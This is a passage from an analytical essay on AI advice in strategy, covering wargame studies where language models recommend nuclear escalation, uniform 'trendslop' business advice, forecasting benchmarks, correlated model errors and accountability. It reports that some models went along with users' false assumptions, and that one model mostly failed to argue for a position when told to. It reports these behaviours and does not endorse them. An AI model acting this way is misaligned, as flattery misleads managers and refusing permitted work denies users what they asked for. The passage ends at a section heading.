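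The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it covered only one small model in one scenario. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice. The effect of temperature may partly result from the scoring. A nuclear attack scored 60 points and a peace move at best minus 2, so at least 30 peace moves were needed to offset one attack. A setting that removes a few random attacks will therefore greatly lower the average score, even if the model's usual choice stays the same.

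Users can also raise escalation, intentionally or not. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. DeepSeek's model then chose a nuclear threat or strike 8 percentage points more often, two other models did so about 4 points more often, and the remaining five showed no clear change. Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

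The language and framing of a request can change how an AI model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and could win at once by launching them. Some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. A commander who saw only the recommendation would not know that the wording had affected it.

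An AI model can change its answer when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. A staff officer would have to ask more than once to see this variation, and could then stop at a convenient answer.

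### How an objective or a menu decides the result

An objective can settle the ranking even when everybody agrees about the likely consequences. Suppose that a government in a border dispute is considering three options, and that the engine's estimates, invented here, are correct. The score is the chance of winning the dispute minus the chance of a major war, multiplied by how much worse a war would be than a win would be good:

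| Option | Chance of winning | Chance of major war | Score if war is ignored | Score if war counts 4 times | Score if war counts 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer talks | 20% | 1% | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Blockade | 40% | 5% | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| Limited strike | 60% | 30% | 60 | −60 | −240 |

Each of the last three columns has a different winner. An instruction such as "resolve the dispute on our terms" doesn't specify how bad a war would be, so an engine that follows it literally will use something like the first of those columns and recommend the strike. The person who typed the instruction may not have meant to accept a 30% chance of war. In the IIASA energy study, the decisive costs were in the input files, but here nobody wrote down the decisive number, which is how heavily a war should count against an option.

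A menu instead removes options before the comparison begins. If nobody lists talks, the blockade ranks first even when war counts ten times as much, because the blockade is the better of the two remaining options. The ranking doesn't show that a better option is missing.

Jensen and colleagues measured how much their answer choices left out by repeating a sample of the questions with an extra choice, "None of the above", and asking the models what they would recommend instead. The models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. For arms control, where the original questions had forced a choice between cooperating and not cooperating, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and every time proposed cooperating on conditions. The effect was not always large, however. Reviewers could match most of the alternatives to an option already on the list, and only one alternative had a nuclear element.

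Free-form moves avoid this problem but create others. A person or another AI system must decide what each move achieves, and that judgement can also rest on a hidden assumption. Games are also harder to compare when the players do different things. A menu is reasonable for an experiment, as long as readers treat the results as choices among the listed options.

### Bounded plans and open strategy

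The DASH tasks were bounded, in that the planners knew the goal, the aircraft and the weapons, and could look up most of the numbers. An expert could check whether an aircraft had enough fuel without knowing how the software had chosen the route. If a plan failed the check, the developers could correct the cause, as they could have with the 70% tool in DASH-2.

Strategy in a crisis has few of these features. Governments disagree about the goal, the options are not fixed, and the result depends on how an opponent responds. As with the KGB's thresholds, nobody can validate advice on nuclear war against past cases. League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with historical crises, human players and games with a mathematically correct solution, though they accept that none would fully solve the problem.

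Historical scenarios are difficult to use as tests because the models' training data includes accounts of them. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The model was repeating the historical record instead of responding to the situation. A planner who tested it only on the real events of 1812 would have missed this flaw because the model's output would have matched them.

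Wargamers disagree about whether AI players belong in open-ended games. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that AI players will ever replace people, who bring grudges, loyalties and forgetfulness to a game as they do to a real crisis. Panda and Reddie see wargames as a way to study human judgement, so they think games between AI players mainly teach us about AI. They would use models to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond and analyse players' notes. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may make future decisions together, so researchers need to study both. This is a good reason to study AI players, but it does not justify treating their moves as forecasts of what people would do.

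*Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the US Marine Corps is due to test an AI opponent against military and civilian staff from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. They will play online in simulated battles with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The AI was built with methods from game theory. Its wins and losses against people trying to beat it will be better evidence of its skill than a panel's view of whether its plans are viable. But the battles have fixed rules, so even a long winning streak would be weak evidence of skill at the "strategic assessment" for which the Pentagon bought Thunderforge.

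## AI advice on company strategy

Company strategy is as open-ended as strategy in a crisis, and many professional planners already use AI for it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, from an Australian business school, cites a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts by the World Economic Forum and the OECD. The main uses were analysing trends (69%) and developing scenarios (63%). In the private sector, 93% said they had the skills to use AI in their work, compared with 53% in the public sector. These specialists rated themselves, so the figures measure confidence and are weak evidence about ordinary managers.

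### How Fazer and Unum kept control of the assumptions

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how two companies used language models in scenario planning. Fazer is a Finnish maker of confectionery and bread, and Unum Limited sells employee benefits in the UK. Both began by writing down their "ghost scenario", the future that their existing strategy took for granted, to find hidden assumptions before making any decisions.

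Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the business relied on. At a two-day workshop in early 2024, 20 senior staff examined eight of these assumptions. The planners then used language models to explore the workshop's findings and turn short scenario descriptions into full narratives, which outside experts reviewed. In one scenario, climate change badly damaged the crops that Fazer depends on, and the countermeasures failed. Until then, the team had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

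Unum started work in January 2025 and needed its scenarios by mid-March. Its strategy team used language models to find sources on 15 topics, then read the sources itself. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs or displacing workers, and worked out chains of events leading to 2040. With senior management's approval, the strategy director had chosen two assumptions for the scenarios to test, one about how AI would change the demand for workers and the other about how far the government would intervene in the labour market. A language model wrote up the scenarios, and the team used AI to make three-minute videos from them.

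In both companies, people framed the question and chose the assumptions, and Ramirez and colleagues do not describe any ranking by AI. This is the lightest degree of delegation. Each assumption can also be traced to a person or team, which would help if anyone later asked whether the directors had met their legal duties.

Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time needed to produce the narratives and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors work for the companies. The article does not measure whether later decisions improved. The videos helped Unum's executives discuss the scenarios, but a film of life in 2040 may also make that future seem more likely than it is.

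A manufacturer described by UNSW BusinessThink used AI to turn a bland supply-chain story into a vivid one about a year-long blockade, and its executives finally invested in local suppliers. Whether that was wise depends partly on how likely a blockade was, which the retelling did not change. UNSW researchers therefore suggest rating each scenario from one to five on probability, harm to current business, urgency and disruption to strategy, then adding the scores. This at least makes managers consider probability and harm together, but the total can't replace the separate ratings, because a minor problem that is urgent and almost certain (5 + 1 + 5 + 1) gets the same 12 points as a remote disaster (1 + 5 + 1 + 5).

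### More options in a four-hour workshop

Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared strategy workshops with and without AI, with 32 managers from three Taiwanese firms. One group of ten used whiteboards and sticky notes. The other 22 managers, in two groups, used an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The managers with AI rated their workshops 4.41 on average for efficient use of time, compared with 3.40 in the group without AI, and were somewhat more satisfied with the insights.

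These results are the managers' perceptions. Even decision quality was measured with a questionnaire they completed after the workshop. Wu also counted what the groups produced. Each group wrote three scenarios, but the AI groups listed an average of 12.5 strategic options, compared with 7 in the group without AI. With only three groups, the difference in options was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), and it could reflect differences between the firms.

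A longer list is useful if it contains a better option, but it also makes the optimizer's curse worse.

### The same strategy for every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked seven AI models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between opposed company strategies, such as offering something distinctive or competing on low cost, and using technology to assist workers or to replace them. They varied the type of company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording of the request. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports 15,000 simulations in total.

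For most of the seven choices, nearly all the models recommended the same option, whatever the company. They favoured distinctive products over low costs, assisting workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the research, notes one exception. ChatGPT tended to favour exploring new opportunities, while other models leaned towards exploiting existing strengths. Detailed descriptions of the company weakened the models' preferences only modestly.

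The researchers called this kind of advice "trendslop" and blamed the training data. Business writers praise "augmentation" and "collaboration" and criticize "commoditization" and hierarchy. The researchers compared the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" who repeats what is popular.

Forcing the models to choose one strategy may make them look more certain than they are. A model that only slightly favors one strategy can still pick it every time, so a near-unanimous result doesn't show how strong the preference is. When the researchers let the models choose freely, the models often recommended both strategies, which can leave a company without clear priorities. Romasanta and colleagues published their results in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine, apparently without an accompanying research paper that gives the full prompts and data.

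### When a uniform answer is right

Some readers of the study objected that repeating established principles is useful, as IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports. They have a point, because advice should vary only if the right answer does. Suppose that 70 of 100 companies would do best with a distinctive product and the other 30 with low prices. These numbers are invented:

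| Adviser | Companies advised correctly |
|---|---|
| Recommends a distinctive product to everyone | 70 |
| Recommends it to 70 companies picked at random, and low prices to the rest | About 58 |
| Studies each company and is right 80% of the time | 80 |

The second adviser gives more varied advice than the first but is wrong more often. Romasanta and colleagues measured how much the advice varied, but not how often it was wrong. Measuring that would have required companies for which somebody knew the right answer.

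Uniform advice still has a serious defect because it carries no information about the case in hand. The blood-drive reports that KGB officers forwarded whether or not an attack was coming had the same defect. A manager who hears "be distinctive" from the first adviser has learned nothing about the company, but may think otherwise if the answer names its products and customers. Rewording the question can add to the overconfidence. If the answer stays the same, it seems to have passed a sensitivity analysis, but the model may be giving little weight to the facts.

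There is little evidence on whether this problem persists. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a pilot replication, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the strategic choices with three kinds of prompt, for a total of 240 runs, or about ten per combination. Both models responded to context, and specific details about an organisation could reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. The sample is small, but the result casts doubt on the idea that models always ignore a company's circumstances. Neither model dates from 2026, and nobody appears to have published a retest on this year's models, so the original percentages may not hold for them.

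### Vague questions and flawed instructions

Managers often ask vague questions. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models on 30 business scenarios, ranging from long-term strategy to daily operations. The models first looked for ambiguities in each request. For example, an instruction to reuse the strategy that worked "during the economic crisis" could refer to 2008 or 2020. Human experts then cleared up the ambiguities, and the models gave their advice.

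Clarification improved the advice at every level of management, especially its adherence to the stated constraints. This is partly expected, since a model can hardly keep to a limit that nobody has made clear. But executives sometimes leave a goal vague on purpose, so that colleagues who disagree can support the same plan. In those cases, whoever answers the model's questions is deciding the company's objectives and should have the authority to do so.

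The researchers also gave the models flawed instructions to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Some models challenged the false assumptions and others went along with them. An automated system, which people had checked, graded the advice on qualities such as justification and practicality. These grades cannot show whether a company that followed the advice would have prospered.

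The same model can show both sycophancy and trendslop, though they seem to be opposite faults. It may give the fashionable answer to a manager who states no view, and repeat a manager's view when it is strongly stated. Either way, the answer doesn't depend on the company's situation.

A model that resists the user can also be less helpful to a manager who wants to hear the other side. Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to make a model argue for the unfashionable option. In the *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow 75% of instructions to argue against its usual preference, while GPT-4o failed to follow 27.5%. Claude kept recommending collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition.

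### Executives and the Nvidia share price

Advice can also affect how confident managers are. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, ran an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Participants saw a recent share price chart for the chip maker Nvidia and privately forecast what the price would be in a month (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then discussed the question with one another, while others consulted ChatGPT.

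The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. The participants who talked to each other became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends and that users deferred to it, while people in a group restrained each other's optimism.

Research on the models themselves supports the first explanation. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expected recent trends in share prices to continue, although trends in individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow.

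The experiment covered only one famous share over a short period. If Nvidia had soared, the same optimism would have looked like good judgement. The increase in confidence is more worrying than the error in the price forecast, because a chatbot can offer little information about next month's share price that investors don't already have.

### Predicting which ventures will raise money

AI has done much better at comparing business ideas. In 2024, Csaszar and colleagues found a 52% correlation between language models' evaluations of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. But agreement with experts is weak evidence of accuracy, because models and experts may make the same mistakes. The models' training data may also have included the outcomes. Some researchers have tried to avoid this second problem, including Doshi and colleagues (2025) in their study of how AI evaluates strategic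 options.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided both problems by using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The models, investors and managers all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The models predicted which project in every pair would raise more, with each pair presented in both orders, for 870 comparisons in all. Three investors with MBA training ranked the 30 projects, and 346 managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into one ranking. The researchers filed all the predictions before the results came in.

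| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five picks, as a share of the most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

This is stronger evidence than agreement with experts, though several details weaken it. The gap between Gemini and the best investor is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so the optimizer's curse applies to its score. In a second set of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, but the strongest models were again among the best. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which may have suited language models better than people.

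The managers did about as well as the leading models in the last column, which matters most to an investor. One project raised more than a third of all the money, so a forecaster who spotted it could score well there despite getting most of the others wrong. The managers ranked the biggest successes near the top but ordered the rest poorly.

The Kickstarter and Nvidia results are compatible. A share price already reflects what investors know, while the Kickstarter projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and a careful reader could find clues to which would raise more. The models also made the Kickstarter predictions alone, whereas executives made the Nvidia forecasts after using ChatGPT. Csaszar and colleagues cite another study in which using language models changed how people thought about a decision but did not necessarily help them predict its outcome. When Csaszar and colleagues combined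 the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check makes a good prediction worse.

That warning applies to ranking many similar proposals from standard summaries, not to choosing a company's strategy, where the outcome also depends on how well the company carries out the plan and how its rivals react. heise online's *AI as boss* reports an earlier University of Cambridge experiment in which GPT-4o beat human decision-makers on many business measures but coped badly with unexpected events. Newer models may cope better, but the Kickstarter test included no rival or market shock.

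### When competitors ask the same models

Advice can be right for one company and wrong for an industry. Suppose that ten bakery companies share a market in which premium bread earns £60 million a year in total and cheap bread £40 million. The companies selling each kind split its profit equally. Five sell premium bread and five sell cheap bread, and each of the cheap bakeries separately asks an AI model whether to switch:

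| | Profit per premium bakery | Profit per cheap bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone switches | £12m | £8m |
| One cheap bakery switches | £10m | £10m |
| All five switch | £6m | No cheap bakeries left |

Switching raises a single bakery's profit from £8 million to £10 million, so the advice is correct if the others don't switch. If all five follow it, each makes £6 million, less than before. The first to go back to cheap bread would have that £40 million to itself. A model advising one bakery could allow for this only with information, or a guess, about the advice the other four were getting. The Diplomacy experiment by Ni and colleagues showed how much accuracy language models lose without access to the other players' orders.

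Asking several models may not help much. In the Kickstarter study, most versions of GPT-5 produced rankings that correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97. Accuracy alone would produce some agreement, but if two rankings each correlate at about 0.7 with the truth and their errors are independent, they should correlate with each other at only about 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). The GPT-5 models therefore shared many of their mistakes. If a company consulted three of them and got the same answer, that agreement would be much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

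Models from different developers can also share a preference. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models advice in the styles of nine cultural regions and asked them to choose. The typical model picked the Nordic style about twice as often as chance, and the models differed in the strength of their preferences but not in the direction. This preference is much weaker than the one Romasanta and colleagues found, since even the most popular style received only about a fifth of the choices. Still, the result suggests that changing supplier would not remove a shared preference.

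If every company can buy the same forecasts, they stop being an advantage. Csaszar and colleagues expect the advantage to go to companies that have private data, ask better questions and act quickly. The benefit of private data depends on the models making full use of it. The trendslop study found that company details changed the answers only modestly, while the pilot replication found a larger effect. Fazer's method relies less on the model's use of private data, because its managers chose which of the company's own assumptions to challenge. A rival that used the same model with a different list of assumptions would have explored different futures.

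## What the cases share and where AI systems differ

Few decisions based on AI advice are old enough for anyone to have traced their consequences. For the older cases, investigators have at least tried:

| Case | What the model decided | Assumption that mattered most | How confidence was expressed | Who answered | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York fire companies | Helped decide which companies to close | Response time can stand for fire protection | "Scientific" data, in court | The fire commissioner, who cited the analysis | Outside researchers challenged it |
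| IIASA energy scenarios | No single decision | Small cost differences and hand-set supply limits | "Robust" conclusions | The team, in print | A newcomer rebuilt the results by hand |
| KGB attack model | Nothing that anyone has shown | Superiority would tempt the United States to attack | A score with fixed thresholds | Nobody | A British agent inside the KGB, then declassified files |
| 2001 livestock cull | Helped decide the cull on neighbouring farms | The disease was still spreading fast | A worst case of 1,000 new cases a day | Ministers, though the inquiry blamed no individual | Vets and later studies compared the dates |
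| COVID-19 | Informed decisions on restrictions | How well distancing would work (2020), how severe Omicron was (2021) | Exact-looking death tolls | Ministers, before a public inquiry | Outsiders varied the published assumptions |
| JPMorgan's risk model | Whether traders were within their limit | Markets moved less than they really did | One dollar figure | Executives and the bank, mainly for the trades | Losses led to two investigations |
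| Traffic forecasts | Helped decide which projects won approval | The highest forecasts needed no correction | One passenger figure | Hardly anyone | Researchers compared forecasts with traffic counts |

### Patterns and exceptions

In most of these cases, people had largely settled the result before the computer ran. New York had decided to close fire companies before it asked which ones. IIASA's analysts set the limits on coal and reactors. In December 2021, officials asked only about a severe Omicron wave. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed any of these choices.

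People outside the modelling team found most of the faults. This is partly because a team that catches its own mistake usually corrects it without a scandal, so the case is less likely to become known. Some insiders also made useful checks. RAND measured how travel distance affected fires, and IIASA's team exposed a misleading figure in Keepin's critique with a five-minute rerun. A safer conclusion is that faults are easier to find when critics have the inputs. Keepin had the input files and the bank analysts had the published Omicron assumptions, but nobody outside the KGB could examine its model.

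Officials also used models as cover for decisions they had other reasons to make, and a model needn't be accurate for that. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock write that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. When he warned his superiors, they replied that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

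Several cases fit these patterns badly. JPMorgan's model contained an error in a formula, and people lost jobs and pay over it. Road forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others, which is hard to attribute to a convenient framing. The case against mild COVID-19 measures in March 2020 held under large changes in the inputs. Early in the foot-and-mouth epidemic, the ministry's modellers were closer to the truth than their minister.

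### Models against unaided judgement

That last example supports an objection to the whole list. If officials had abandoned the models, they would have relied on their own judgement, which might have been worse.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things about a person, such as whether a patient will recover. In the "clinical" method, an expert weighs the facts informally, while in the "mechanical" method, a formula combines them the same way every time. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* and found that the mechanical method almost always did as well or better. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the exceptions at no more than 5%.

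The average advantage is modest, however. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in a third to a half of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate.

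Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts is closer to policy. About 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions over many years. (CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) gives 82,361, probably because it counts the probability for each possible answer separately.) The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. According to CNN Money, the best experts explained at most 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude algorithms explained 25% to 30% and sophisticated ones 47%.

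Tetlock also found that the worst forecasters were confident people who applied one analytical tool to everything. Better forecasters combined several tools and often said "maybe". His results are a reason to prefer formal models to experts, but also to be cautious about relying on a single model.

Most of this research concerns questions that come up repeatedly. A hospital can compare a formula with thousands of patients' outcomes, so the formulas that beat the clinicians had been checked against known results. Nobody had comparable outcomes for nuclear first strikes or for energy supply in 2030. The research shows that a tested formula usually beats an expert, but it provides much less evidence about untested formulas.

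A better argument for models in such cases is that judgement also contains hidden assumptions. A minister who favours breeder reactors may believe, without saying so, that they will be slightly cheaper. Keepin could find IIASA's assumed 2% cost advantage because somebody had typed it into a file. This is a good reason to keep using models, but it doesn't justify the confidence officials placed in these ones.

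### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now have their own forecasting record. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

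In late 2025 the best AI model scored 0.102 and trailed the superforecasters by 0.017. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

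Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, working mostly alone, although they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, also objected that AI systems see the market price for some questions and may largely copy it, a problem that new human forecasts would not solve. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were shown, and that no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it.

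The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest with up-to-date human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of leading AI forecasters against the site's professionals, with zero meaning a tie:

| Season | AI team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
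| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four professionals still finished above every individual AI system in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus tournament open to the public. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete, and has since worked with an AI forecasting company. Together, these results put the best AI systems about level with the best human forecasters on clearly defined questions.

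Strategy mostly depends on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a council builds a wall. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but still think AI is behind top superforecasters.

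Even a correct conditional forecast can give bad advice. Suppose that a shop cuts its prices mainly when demand is weak, and that weak and strong years are equally common. The numbers are invented:

| | Chance that sales fall, prices cut | Chance that sales fall, prices unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Weak years (prices cut in 90% of them) | 60% | 80% |
| Strong years (prices cut in 10% of them) | 10% | 20% |
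| All years | 55% | 26% |

Cutting prices helps in both kinds of year. But most cuts happen in weak years, so sales fall twice as often after a cut. A forecaster who accurately reported the bottom row would therefore discourage the owner from a good policy. The owner needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices in otherwise identical circumstances. Nobody can run the same year twice, so the institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing.

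Forecasters with a good average record can also be weak in a particular field. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI solved one soon afterward.

The lesson about overconfidence applies less to short, well-defined questions as models improve, because users can check a long public record that the KGB and IIASA never had. It still applies almost fully to untested questions about what a new strategy would cause.

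### Assumptions without an input file

Some of an AI engine's assumptions come from its training and others from the wording of the request. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes how an answer to an open-ended question depends on unstated choices about framing and values and can change with superficial changes in wording. No file lists these choices, so a critic cannot copy them out as Keepin did.

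In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out nearly 5,000 statistical analyses of three datasets to measure how much instructions affect the results. All the agents working on a dataset tested the same hypothesis, but some received neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and others were told to look for supporting results. A second AI system discarded about a third of the analyses as unsound. Among the rest, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions.

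Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Most of the shift came from telling the agents to find support, so a manager's passing hint may do less harm than a request to "make the case" for a plan. These were data analyses by models from 2025, and strategic advice could be more or less sensitive to such prompting. Still, the lesson about hidden assumptions probably applies more strongly to engines that generate consequences as text. It applies unchanged to engines that run an ordinary simulation, because the simulation's rules can still be inspected.

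The lesson about framing applies to both kinds, and will still apply as models improve. Even a perfectly accurate flood model cannot determine how much weight a council should give to lost trade relative to damaged houses.

The same experiment is relevant when officials use models to justify decisions they have already made. RAND's formula produced a ranking, which the fire commissioner had to explain to the court, but an AI engine can also write the explanation. The agents wrote reports for opposite conclusions from the same data, and many on both sides passed the audit, so a well-argued report was weak evidence that its conclusion was right. This problem is likely to grow as models write better, because officials will more easily get a respectable justification for whatever they already want to do.

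### Longer lists and shared advice

Older models mostly scored options that people had listed, while an AI engine can also invent them. Longer lists worsen the optimizer's curse, but greater accuracy reduces it. In the earlier example of a ministry choosing between projects, the winner of ten was overrated by 27 points when the typical error was 20. If better models halved that error, the winner of 1,000 would be overrated by about 23 points, slightly less than before even though the list is a hundred times longer. Whether this lesson matters more or less for AI engines depends on whether the lists grow faster than the errors shrink, and on whether the errors are independent.

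They may not be, even between companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. For forecasters whose errors are equally large and average zero, the benefit of averaging is:

error of the average ÷ error of one forecaster = √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

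Here k is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by 32% when r is 0.2, but by only 8% when r is 0.77.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates the models' shared bias. If three sensible forecasters each give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, all will be wrong by the same amount, whichever side comes up. The human range also comes from other research, which may have used different questions. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that accounts for agreement due to accuracy, and found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

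Most of the older models served one organisation each. Spiro compares organisations that share AI models to banks that all used similar risk models, so that their investments looked diversified until they failed together. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes theoretical work showing that everyone can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each of them had. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for choosing differently, whereas people diverged.

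Separate advice to each rival can also reduce competition. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) had people play competing producers and found that such advice could lead to outcomes resembling collusion, without any agreement between the players.

Shared tools don't always produce shared plans. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasts had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared and found none, though the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that programmers' entries in coding contests had become more alike in wording but not in approach. The risk of shared plans is still larger than it was for a fire department's own model, and it seems to grow as models improve.

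### Cheap reruns

AI makes it much easier to look for weak assumptions. When 164 research teams analysed the same financial data to see how far their answers would differ, the work took about 27 person-years. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the exercise with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558.

They then built a system to test published research. One agent lists the choices researchers could reasonably have made in a study, a second rejects the invalid ones before seeing any results, a third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks the work. Applied to ten management studies, the system reproduced all the original estimates, then produced 1,755 alternatives at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The direction of the published effects mostly held, but their statistical significance often did not. The published papers mostly did not mention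 the choices most able to overturn their conclusions.

Today a critic with IIASA's input files could vary each cost separately in an afternoon, instead of raising them all at once as the team did. This weakens the lesson that it takes a determined outsider to find a fault, provided that outsiders can get access and somebody wants to know the answer.

The agents also overlook some approaches. In Gao and Xiao's first experiment, they explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of their answers. The answers converged when the agents saw the top-rated reports, but largely because the agents imitated those reports, and agreement reached by imitation adds little evidence.

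A search can also miss choices that nobody thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues were missing from the fixed list used to classify them, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. IIASA's second, cheaper coal plant was one such choice. An agent that varied only the costs in the official documentation would have missed it, but one that read the input file might have found it quickly.

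## Who answers for a decision that an AI system recommended

When a simulation is easy to rerun, its faults are easier to find, but somebody still has to answer for the decision. In the older cases people often did, at least in part. New York's fire commissioner defended his closures in federal court, and JPMorgan's chief executive lost half his pay for 2012.

People who fear that nobody will answer for AI advice assume that, to answer for a decision, a person must have had the power to decide otherwise, have understood enough to judge it, and owe somebody an explanation. If an AI scenario engine removes any of these conditions for everyone involved, it creates an accountability gap.

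### How an engine can weaken each condition

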